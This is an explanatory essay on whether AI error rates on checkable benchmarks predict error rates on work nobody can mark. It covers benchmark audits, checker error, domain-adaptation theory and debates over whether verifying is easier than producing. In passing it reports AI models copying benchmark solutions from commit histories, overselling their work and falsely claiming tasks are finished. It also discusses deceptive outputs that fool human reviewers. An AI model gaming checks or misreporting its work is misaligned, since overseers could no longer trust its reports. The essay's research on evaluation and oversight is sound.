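# Do AI error rates where answers can be checked predict error rates where they cannot?

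## What can be checked, and what it means for one error rate to predict another

Developers measure large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with some way of marking the answers. People also use these models for much work that no benchmark covers. A software company might ask a model to repair a bug in its payment code and to advise on which research projects to fund over the next five years. The company can run the repaired code against a suite of tests and know within minutes whether it works. Nobody can mark the advice today. Parts of it may turn out right or wrong in five years, parts concern projects that the company will never start, and two good research directors may disagree about what sound advice would look like. If the model gets 5% of such bug fixes wrong, the company would like to know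 whether that figure helps predict how often its advice is wrong.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper about handing AI safety research over to AI agents, draws nearly the same contrast. Its example of a task with clear criteria for success is writing code for an experiment, and one of its examples of a task on which human judges make systematic errors is steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions.

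### The basic terms

A task is checkable when a test, a proof checker, an answer key or an expert can reliably mark its output right or wrong within an acceptable time and budget. If nobody can currently do this, the task is uncheckable. The ground truth is the correct answer used to mark an output, such as 408 for the question "what is 17 times 24?" A model's error rate on a set of tasks is the share of its outputs that are wrong when judged against the ground truth. A model that answers 12 out of 200 questions wrong has an error rate of 6% and an accuracy of 94%.

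Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers and about eighty of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is low where its accuracy is low. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a model gives the correct date of a battle, the user objects, and the model switches to the user's wrong date. Researchers can count such reversals because they know the correct date. To identify sycophantic praise of a user's business plan, they would first have to know whether the plan deserved the praise.

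Checkability comes in degrees. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) sets a high standard for test tasks, which requires a program that is almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. It also offers a rough test of whether a task description is precise enough. If two experts each wrote a marking program from the description alone, any answer that passed one program should pass the other.

Another common scale runs from "crisp" to "fuzzy", terms that Bowkis and colleagues take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks have clear criteria that experts agree on, and fuzzy tasks lack them. A fuzzy task may still be easy to mark. For example, hardly anyone could write down the rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet anyone can tell whether a model got it right. Conversely, predicting who will win an election ten years from now has clear criteria, but nobody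 can mark the answer yet. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "fuzzy" more broadly, for any task that is hard to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell if the work met it.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Even on a checkable task, the number that a benchmark yields is not quite the model's error rate, because the check makes mistakes of its own. Write *e* for the model's true error rate, *a* for the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that the check passes as right) and *r* for the share of right outputs that the check fails. Then

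measured error rate = *e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*r*.

If a model is wrong 5% of the time, and the check accepts 20% of wrong answers (*a*) and rejects 10% of right ones (*r*), the measured error rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. As models improve and the true error rate *e* approaches zero, the measured rate approaches *r*, and nearly all the measured errors are right answers that the check rejected.

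Something similar happened to the most widely used coding benchmarks. SWE-bench takes resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, gives a model the report and the unrepaired code, and runs hidden tests on the model's repair. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers screen each of 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best models reached 80.9% on it. OpenAI then had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws. In 35.5% the tests enforced implementation details that the problem never specified, and in 18.8% they covered functions outside the description. For example, the tests for one problem from pylint, a code-checking tool, import a function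 called `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the problem, so a working repair that uses any other name fails.

The 59.4% applies to a sample of hard problems, not the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Since the best models were failing only 19%, flawed problems could have accounted for most of their failures. Flawed problems did not account for every failure, because models passed some problems that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly call for, and the model recalled the parameter from the software's release history in its written reasoning. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original human fixes or the exact wording of some problems, which means that they had been trained on this material.

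OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and two separate reviews of those tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the share as about 30%. Most of the flaws cause correct work to fail, because the tests are too strict or the task descriptions are misleading or omit what the tests require. Other tests were too lax and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

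*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another LessWrong post, reports an independent audit of the full set that put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%. OpenAI's counts include tasks with lax tests, which do not make a task unsolvable. Without those tasks, the counts drop to roughly 23% and 25%, closer to the audit's range.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI's figures indicate, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least about a third of the broken tasks must have counted as passes. Lax tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses at hidden names may explain some more. Copying may also have contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions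 from the projects' commit histories.

Other benchmarks have the same problem to different degrees. *VADE* (2026) introduces 186 professional tasks in fields such as finance and law, and human reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of them. In nine of the 12, the marking scheme required something that the question did not. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no model had legitimately passed. Only 78 held up as candidates for real difficulty, although all 125 would look hard from the scores alone. Of the other 47, 14 had a broken oracle (the reference solution meant to show that the task is possible), and most of the rest had no certified solution.

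Faults like these distort some comparisons more than others. A test that rejects every model's correct work raises all their measured error rates but doesn't change their ranking. It also produces correlated errors, meaning that different models fail the same items more often than they would by chance, even though their work was correct. A test that only a model with prior knowledge of the answer can pass also changes the ranking.

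### Why nobody can mark some work

The most obvious reason work goes unchecked is the cost of checking it. Someone could trace every claim in a 300-page report on a takeover target back to its source, but that might take as long as writing the report. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of verification as rising with the delay before feedback arrives and with the scarcity of experienced people. When that cost exceeds the budget, firms deploy the work without expert oversight. Checking can also be dangerous. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that the most direct check on a piece of work is often to act on it and watch what happens. Checking a drug that way could kill people.

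In other cases the answer can be checked only later, as with a forecast that resolves on a set date. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* names corporate strategy, macroeconomic policy and venture capital as fields where the wait lasts years and makes auditing prohibitively expensive. Griffin observes that even a document on company culture might eventually be graded by its effect on profit. That grade would be noisy, since profit depends on many other things and nobody can observe how the company would have done with a different document.

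Sometimes people dispute the standard itself. This happens even inside benchmarks with answer keys. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviews Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and leaves 689 of them as "uncertain", some because experts disagreed and could not settle the matter. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the target output. *H*(*Y*) measures the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the prompt, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) the part of it that the prompt removes. Their ratio, *R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*), is a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed. The shortfall has two parts:

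1 − *R*\* = *δ*ᵣ + *δ*ᵤ.

More information would remove *δ*ᵣ, as when further tests settle a diagnosis, but nothing would remove *δ*ᵤ, because the right output in creative writing or open-ended advice depends on taste and culture and has no fixed value. Majumdar calls tasks with a positive *δ*ᵤ "unverifiable", a narrower term than "uncheckable", since a question can have one fixed answer that is impractical to find.

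Finally, there may be no expert who can judge the answer reliably. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. A panel of the best physicists in 1880 would have marked "there is no aether" wrong. This is a problem only when human judgement is the only check available. A proof too long for any mathematician to follow is still checkable if a computer can verify each step.

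Real tasks combine these reasons, and all of them apply to advice on research strategy. When checking an answer takes too much time or money, the correct answer arrives late, or experts lack the knowledge to judge it, the model has an error rate but nobody knows it. When the standard is in dispute, there may be no ground truth, and then there is no error rate to predict until someone picks a standard.

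### Training against automatic checks

Developers use checkable answers to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker grades each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to build such a training environment. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. According to Wei, training is easier when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with quality, and the checks can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

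If Wei is right, models get the most practice on the tasks where their error rates are easiest to measure. Experiments are needed to show whether the skill carries over to other work. This training also rewards any wrong answer that passes the check. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that current models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on harder and larger tasks. His report is one researcher's experience, not a measured rate, but it gives some reason to doubt that errors on short, well-specified tasks are representative of errors elsewhere.

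When a model is measured on one set of tasks and used on another, statisticians call the difference a distribution shift. Some of this shift is unavoidable when the model is used on tasks whose answers cannot be checked. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, and that even a deliberate effort to collect more would probably miss the fuzziest ones, because work such as strategy documents and exploratory research is so hard to mark.

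### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that one error rate predicts another can mean that models rank in the same order by error rate on checkable and uncheckable tasks. It can also mean that a given error rate on checkable tasks, say 5%, implies a similar rate, or some other known rate, on uncheckable ones. Or it can mean that when a developer cuts errors on checkable tasks by a given amount, errors on uncheckable tasks fall by a similar or at least predictable amount.

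Invented numbers for three models make the first two easier to tell apart.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on checkable tasks | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Uncheckable tasks, if only the ranking carries over | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Uncheckable tasks, if only the level roughly carries over | 9% | 8% | 18% |

A customer choosing between A and B needs the ranking, and would choose wrongly in the bottom row. A hospital deciding whether to rely on A at all needs the level, and would badly misjudge A's error rate in the middle row. To see how improvement can fail to carry over, suppose a developer's new model lowers the error rate on checkable tasks from 20% to 5%, but on uncheckable tasks only from 60% to 58%. The new model still ranks above the old one on both kinds of task, but almost none of the improvement has carried over. If the error rate on uncheckable tasks had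 fallen to 45%, the full 15-point improvement would have carried over, though the error rate would still be far higher than on checkable tasks.

So evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A perfect match of levels for every model would guarantee all three, but measured levels match only approximately, and leading models are often within a few points of each other, so an approximate match does not guarantee the other two. The same distinctions apply to calibration and sycophancy. For example, the model that is most sycophantic on factual questions may also be the most sycophantic about business plans, but its rate could be several times higher for business plans.

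The marking scheme can hide improvement. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. Pass-or-fail marking made success look sudden, while finer marking showed steady partial progress from years earlier. The earliest models' attempts were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. This is a single task, but it suggests that whether a task can be checked depends partly on how good the models are.

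### Stand-in tasks

Nobody can directly test a prediction about the error rate on work that can't be checked. Testing whether a 5% error rate on bug fixes predicts the error rate on research advice would require measuring the error rate on research advice, and anyone who could do that could check the advice. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training. If people can't evaluate performance on a task, they can't measure how well a skill generalises to it.

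Researchers get around this with stand-in tasks, which some people cannot check, or cannot check yet, but for which the experimenter has or will get the correct answers. Some of these tasks rely on a gap in expertise. A biologist can mark an answer about protein folding that a lawyer cannot, so an experimenter can have the lawyer stand in for people who cannot check a model's work and use the biologist's marks as the ground truth. Much research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people or weaker models to judge the work of stronger models, uses this design. In its best-known form, sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model with some aid and experts then mark the result.

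The design depends on how accurate the experts are. *DeepFact* (2026) tested this by taking sentences from AI-written research reports, altering some to introduce factual errors of the kinds models make, and mixing these into the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they knew the right verdicts without needing to be specialists themselves. They concluded that unaided expert checking of such reports is unreliable, which means that a study with experts as its answer key has an *a* and an *r* of its own.

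The other kind of stand-in is a question the model answers before the correct answer is known, as with forecasts. Researchers can also use past events, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest research projects that finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. An experimenter gives the model the notes and code from partway through such a project and compares what it does next with what turned out to be right. The results must not have leaked into the training data, and the SWE-bench audits show how easily this happens. Questions that can be clearly settled by a given date are also unrepresentative, because they are tidier than most of what a company wants to know about its research.

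Each design reproduces one or two of the reasons work goes unchecked. The gap in expertise reproduces cases where the judge knows too little to assess the work, and the delay reproduces cases where the answer is not yet known. Neither reproduces cases where people disagree about the standard for judging the work, and the expert design works only for questions that some human can answer.

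## When a measured error rate carries over in theory

Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which a rate measured on one set of cases holds for another. An ordinary survey can meet these conditions easily, but they become harder to meet as the tasks people give a model differ more from the tasks used to test it.

### Random samples

Suppose a model has summarized 10,000 contracts for a company, and a lawyer needs half an hour to check each summary. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours, so the company picks 200 at random, and the lawyer finds 12 wrong. The estimated error rate for all 10,000 is 6%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10%. If the lawyer had checked 2,000 and found 120 wrong, the interval would have been about 5% to 7%. This inference doesn't depend on how the model works, because every summary was equally likely to be picked, so the ones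 the lawyer read differ from the rest only by chance.

A random sample is therefore enough when the only obstacle is the total cost of checking. It doesn't help with outputs that the lawyer could not mark even if they landed in the sample. Suppose that 30% of a model's outputs are of that kind, that each of them is nevertheless either right or wrong, and that the model is wrong on 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is

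0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × *u*,

where *u* is the unknown error rate on the uncheckable outputs. Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate lies somewhere between 3.5% and 33.5%. Checking more of the checkable outputs makes the 5% more precise but hardly narrows that range. To narrow it, someone has to assume a link between *u* and the measured rate.

### A different mix of tasks

One modest assumption is that the test and the real work contain the same kinds of task in different proportions. Suppose a model errs on 2% of routine items and 30% of hard ones. If 90% of the test items are routine, its error rate on the test is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If 40% of a customer's work is routine, its error rate on that work is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%.

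A customer who knows both mixes can work out the 18.8% by reweighting the test results. Each routine item on the test counts for 0.4/0.9, or a little under half an item, and each hard item counts for 0.6/0.1, or six. This heavy weight magnifies chance variation in the hard-item results. A 200-item test has only 20 hard items, and 6 errors out of 20 are compatible with a true rate on hard items of anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The true overall rate for the customer could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 32%.

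A change in the mix can also change how models rank and make an improvement look more valuable than it is. In the table, model B makes more routine errors than model A but fewer hard ones. The last row shows model A after its developer has eliminated every routine error.

| | Routine items | Hard items | Test (90% routine) | Customer's work (40% routine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 18.8% |
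| Model B | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Model A, improved | 0% | 30% | 3.0% | 18.0% |

Model A has the lower error rate on the test but the higher one on the customer's work. The improvement removes more than a third of its errors on the test but about 4% of its errors in use. A change in the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking unless one model is better on every kind of task.

Reweighting works only if the error rate within each class stays the same. If the customer's hard items are harder than the test's, and the model gets 45% of them wrong, the true error rate is 27.8%, but the reweighted estimate is still 18.8%. The test must also contain items from every class the customer needs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the general version of these two requirements, which statisticians call covariate shift.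 Every kind of input that appears in use must also appear in the test data, and the chance that a given input has a given answer must be the same in both.

Uncheckable tasks fail the first requirement almost by definition, because a test with an answer key can't include them. A developer can get around this by using broader classes, so that "hard" covers both olympiad mathematics, which a test can include, and research strategy, which it can't. But then the developer is only guessing that error rates are equal within the class. Training with automatic checks gives models far more practice on the checkable tasks in the class, which is one reason to doubt that guess (see Section 1).

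Majumdar's reliability ceiling supplies another. A model sees only the prompt, and processing can lose information about the right output but cannot create any. The ceiling is therefore 1 for a formal proof, where the problem statement settles what counts as correct, and lower for open-ended advice. Two tasks could therefore take a person equally long and still differ in how reliable any model could ever be. (The ceiling limits an information measure, and it does not translate directly into an error rate.)

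Majumdar looks for signs of such ceilings in benchmarks where the five best models now score about the same, which suggests that progress has stalled. The mathematics benchmarks where this has happened all have near-perfect top scores. Scores have stalled well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks and on two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC. This fits the theory, but scores would also stall below the maximum if the marking scheme failed some good essays.

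### A bound with one unknowable term

Computer scientists who study domain adaptation, the use of a predictor on data unlike the data that trained it, have tried to do without the assumption of equal error rates. Their best-known result comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers predictors that sort inputs into two classes, such as a program that labels product reviews favorable or unfavorable. The source is the kind of data with known answers, and the target is the kind on which people will use the predictor. For any predictor *h* in the set of predictors under consideration,

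*e*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *e*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

Here *e*ₜ(*h*) and *e*ₛ(*h*) are the error rates on the target and the source. The term *d* is a divergence between the two kinds of input. Half of it, ½*d*, is the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in the set, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Finding it requires only the inputs, not the right answers. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single predictor in the set achieves.

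The proof compares *h* with the best single predictor, *h*\*. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, they disagree on the target at most ½*d* more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most as often as their two source error rates combined. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus ½*d* plus *λ*, where *λ* is the sum of the source and target error rates of *h*\*.

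If the source error is 5% and ½*d* is 10%, the bound puts the target error at no more than 17% when *λ* is 2%, and no more than 55% when *λ* is 40%. But *λ* includes an error rate on the target, so calculating it requires the missing target answers.

*λ* can be large without any outward sign, as film and car reviews show. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. A simple program that gives each word a fixed weight cannot treat it correctly in both, so no such program does well on both films and cars. A developer who has answers only for the film reviews cannot discover this by counting words in the car reviews, because the counts don't show what the reviewers meant.

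A richer set of predictors, such as all the settings of a large neural network, lowers *λ*, since it probably includes one that uses context to tell thrillers from cars. But it also includes pairs of predictors that agree on nearly every film review and disagree on nearly every car review, which pushes ½*d* towards 100%. At that point the bound allows any error rate. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a high value gives no reason to think that the actual error rate is high and cannot show that a measured rate fails to carry over.

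### Why unlabelled data is not enough

A company usually has plenty of examples of the work it wants done, even if it has no answers for them. Garg and colleagues prove that these examples and a thorough set of test results are not enough to estimate a model's error rate on that work without further assumptions. This is true even with complete knowledge of the test data, its answers and the inputs that occur in the work, which no one has in practice. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the work can be determined only if this knowledge, combined with assumptions about how the work differs from the test, leaves just one possibility for how answers depend on inputs in the work. Anyone who knew that dependence could also work out the best possible predictor for the work, so finding out how often a model is wrong is as hard as finding out what the best answers are.

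The following example uses whole numbers in place of the overlapping bell curves in their illustration. A clinic has 100 patients, and 50 of them have flu. Of those 50, 45 have a cough, and so do 15 of the 50 without flu. A crude program labels everyone who coughs as having flu. It misses 5 cases and raises 15 false alarms, an error rate of 20%. In a second town, 84 of 100 patients cough, and nobody has tested any of them for flu.

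Perhaps flu is more common in the second town, but people with flu are as likely to cough as in the first town, and so are people without it. Then 90 patients have flu, of whom 81 cough, and 3 of the other 10 cough too. The program is wrong about 12 patients. Or perhaps coughing is more common for some other reason, such as smoke, and a patient with a cough has the same chance of flu as in the first town, as does a patient without one. Then the program is wrong about 21 of the 84 who cough and 2 of the 16 who don't, or 23 in all. The records from the two towns are the same in both cases, so any formula that gives the correct 12% in one case is wrong in the other. If neither assumption holds, the error rate could be anything.

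Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy, including their own, works for every kind of shift. Their method estimates accuracy from a model's confidence. Good estimates are still possible under the theorem, but every estimate relies on some assumption about how the new tasks differ from the old, whether or not anyone has stated it. Evidence such as the straight-line relations that researchers have observed between accuracies on different tests can make such an assumption more or less believable.

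### Track records and human experts

People made this kind of inference about each other long before they made it about software. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon's reasoning, or an investor who cannot judge a geologist's, still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can consider how they argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they hold, and what interests might bias them, but Goldman thinks their track records may be the best evidence.

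Goldman argues that a novice who can't judge experts' present claims may still be able to judge their earlier ones, because a claim that a novice can't check at one time can become checkable later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer's past eclipse predictions have come true, a novice has evidence that the astronomer knows something most people don't, and may reasonably place some trust in the astronomer's claims that nobody outside the field can test.

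The eclipse case is statistically close to random sampling, because the same calculation produces the predictions for next year and for 2130, and the date has little to do with how likely the calculation is to be wrong. The argument is weaker for the same astronomer's views on what happened before the Big Bang, which may rest on different methods and may never become checkable. Goldman treats expertise as a stock of knowledge together with the skill to apply it to new questions in the field. If one skill produces both kinds of answer, their error rates should be related. But a good record on eclipses doesn't prove that one skill produces both, and assuming that it does is much like assuming that *λ* is small.

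The assumption is also more plausible for astronomers than for language models. Astronomers learn the same physics for questions they can test and questions they can't, and no one selected them only for accuracy on eclipses. Developers select models for their scores on checkable tasks, so a good record on those tasks may partly reflect that selection.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when an expert's intuition can be trusted. The two psychologists came from opposing traditions, Kahneman having documented errors of judgement and Klein having studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with feedback. Chess meets both conditions,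 but picking individual stocks and making long-term political forecasts do not, no matter how experienced the forecaster is.

These conditions explain why error rates are low on some tasks. A model trained with automatic checks on programming has a regular environment and an enormous amount of feedback, so by Kahneman and Klein's account it should perform well there. Advice on a five-year research program provides almost no feedback, and the regularities may be weak too. Skill at such advice would have to come from practice at other tasks, and the two conditions do not explain when such transfer is possible.

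Kahneman and Klein give a reason for caution about such transfer. They describe professionals whose expertise is "fractionated", meaning they are skilled at some tasks in their job but not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse with soft signs of fraud. In terms of the mix example, the error rates differ between classes that look like one class from outside. The professionals often don't notice where their skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide to it.

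Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing between patients, and so spread the disease to those predicted to develop it. A novice following Goldman's advice would have trusted this physician because of the excellent track record, but the outcomes in that record were not independent of the predictions.

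### What a checker leaves behind

So far the error rate has been a property of the model's raw output. In practice, a checker often screens the output first, and this changes both how many errors users meet and which ones. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A checker that catches 95% of the errors and passes all the correct work accepts 81 outputs. One of them is wrong, or about 1%. A checker that catches only 50% accepts 90 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, or 11%. With *e*, *a* and *r* as in section 1, the error rate among accepted outputs is

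*ea* / [*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)].

Suppose a model gets 20% of its bug fixes wrong, but a software company's test suite catches most of the bad ones, so only about 1% of the fixes the company accepts contain errors. If the model's research advice is also wrong 20% of the time and nothing screens it, the company receives all of those errors. The model's own error rate has carried over, but the rate the company experiences has risen from about 1% to 20%. Any comparison between checkable and uncheckable work has to state whether the rates are from before or after checking.

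The errors that get past a checker also differ in type from the ones it catches. If the tests on a payment system check totals and dates, most of the errors they miss will be ones that affect neither, such as security holes. How often these errors appear in accepted work is therefore a poor guide to how often the model makes other kinds.

A checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer to a task if the model can keep trying. Imagine that the model can never solve 20 of the 100 tasks, and that each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing the checker. If the company lets the model try up to 14 times per task, about half of the 20 impossible tasks end with an accepted wrong answer. About 11% of the accepted work is then wrong, the same as with one attempt per task and the checker that accepts 50% of wrong answers. Training against a fallible checker creates the same problem over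 many more attempts.

In Majumdar's theory, errors can build up as a model writes a long output, because each new piece depends on earlier ones. The theory puts an upper limit on the accumulated error for outputs whose parts depend mainly on their neighbors, as in code. For free-form writing, where distant parts depend on each other, it gives a lower limit instead. An ideal verifier that periodically corrected the text as the model wrote would keep the errors down, but long strategic documents, which are free-form, have no such verifier.

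### Is checking easier than producing?

How many errors remain after checking depends on how well people can check, with or without AI help. Everyday experience suggests that checking work is often easier than doing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of sudoku, where a solution takes time to find but moments to confirm, and the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write though people can quickly tell whether the site works. Two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, have long disputed whether this holds for work in general.

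Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposes building AI systems that are just good enough to help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The proposal relies on people being able to recognize good research when an AI system produces it. In a 2022 debate under the post, Wentworth objected that selecting for research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer.

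Wentworth supports this with a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would take for a good proposal, the ones that really are good have to satisfy an additional, complicated condition, and each such condition cuts the number of candidates exponentially. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ documents would persuade a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a document picked at random from the persuasive ones is almost certainly wrong, and selecting harder for persuasiveness doesn't help.

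Christiano answered that the argument would equally imply that human research that persuades other researchers is almost always wrong, which it isn't. He thought the important question was whether the process that produces a document can do good work more easily than it can fake it. He conceded that faking is obviously easier when the evaluation is short. When the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are looking for flaws, he expected good work to soon become the easier way to pass, although this depends on the kind of work. Wentworth replied that people can examine the reasoning behind their own proposals and show it to others, and that a whole line of reasoning is harder for a person to fake than its result. An AI system may reason so differently from a person that it can produce a convincing human-style explanation more easily than it can actually reason that way.

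Christiano's strongest evidence comes from established fields such as mathematics, physics and computer science. He argues that people in these fields recognize good work far more easily than they produce it, even when nobody has formally stated what they are looking for. He makes the same claim about cryptography, where recognizing a good cryptosystem is easier than designing one, and recognizing an attack is easier than inventing it. In his view, people's mistakes in checking show only that checking isn't trivial. Wentworth accepts that checking is easier in such fields but attributes this to precise formulations of the concepts that matter, which alignment research lacks. Another participant questions the cipher example, suggesting that most of the effort behind AES, a widely used cipher, may have gone into learning what attacks to look for, with perhaps a tenth as much going into the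 design itself. If so, checking a cipher seems easier than designing one only because earlier researchers had already worked out what attacks to look for.

Two years later, Wentworth (2024) made the case using ordinary purchases in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that close research into his keyboard, chair or refrigerator would usually reveal flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know which features to examine, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the flaws. Wentworth later gave the example of a chair, desk and screen that put the neck at a slightly awkward angle. Nobody notices on the first day, and by the time the neck hurts, the cause is hard to trace. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to have the same trouble spotting flaws.

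He also describes a product that works only if each of 100 workers has done a part correctly. If it fails at launch, a worker who built one connector may never find out whether the connector was at fault. Hindsight doesn't help in that case, although it does make Goldman's eclipse predictions checkable.

Commenters objected that Wentworth was arguing against the wrong claim. Christiano's position is that checking is easier than producing, and Wentworth's household examples show only that checking isn't easy. One commenter wrote that hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter to the argument only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another had the opposite experience with shopping and found, on closer study, that popular products mostly contain clever features a buyer would never have thought of. Wentworth agreed that his claim is testable but said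 that testing it would be expensive. Christiano did not reply to the post.

The commenters are right about the logic, but the error rate of accepted work depends on the false acceptance rate, which can be high even when checking is easier than producing. Suppose a reviewer can check in one day what took a month to produce, but misses half the errors. Checking is then far easier than producing, as Christiano holds, yet if 20% of the original work was wrong, about 11% of what the reviewer accepts is wrong. Wentworth has the stronger case on this point when he argues that a single dangerous property that people can't verify, such as whether an AI system is strategically deceptive, is enough to make delegation fail. His argument concerns catastrophic failures, where one miss may be too many. A company that wants its research advice to be right nine times out of ten can tolerate more misses.

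A reviewer can lower the false acceptance rate by refusing anything that is difficult to check. For example, no procedure can tell for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but a buyer who wants a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously do so. Leike argues in the 2022 discussion that wrongly rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, because a model can always produce more. Rejecting correct work does raise the share of errors in what is accepted, but only moderately if the checker is otherwise good. If the 95% checker also rejects half of the correct work, that share rises from about 1.2% to 2.4%. But Leike thinks it unlikely that unaided people could reliably keep out every bad proposal, and puts more hope in people who have AI help with the checking. Refusing unclear work is also possible only when the question has some answer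 that is easy to check, and a request for a five-year research strategy may have none.

Neither Wentworth nor Christiano gives a measured false acceptance rate for the kind of work they disagree about. Such measurements come from mathematics, code and other fields with an answer key or a test. Applying them to research strategy assumes that the checker's error rate carries over, which is no safer than assuming that the model's does.

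## How far accuracy correlates across benchmarks

Researchers can't measure error rates on uncheckable work, but they can measure how error rates correlate across checkable tests. They have now run hundreds of models on many of the same tests, and models that do well on one usually do well on the others.

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is 1 when the models' scores on two tests fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on each test.

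### From many scores to one number

Suppose 30 models take 12 tests, which gives 360 scores. If the scores rise and fall together across models, one number for each model and one weight for each test can reproduce most of the differences between models. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests, finds these numbers and weights and measures how much of the variation between models they explain. Each set of numbers and weights is called a factor, and the analysis can look for a second and third factor to explain the remaining variation. Even random scores produce factors that explain some variation by chance, so researchers often keep only the factors that explain more than those found in random data of the same size.

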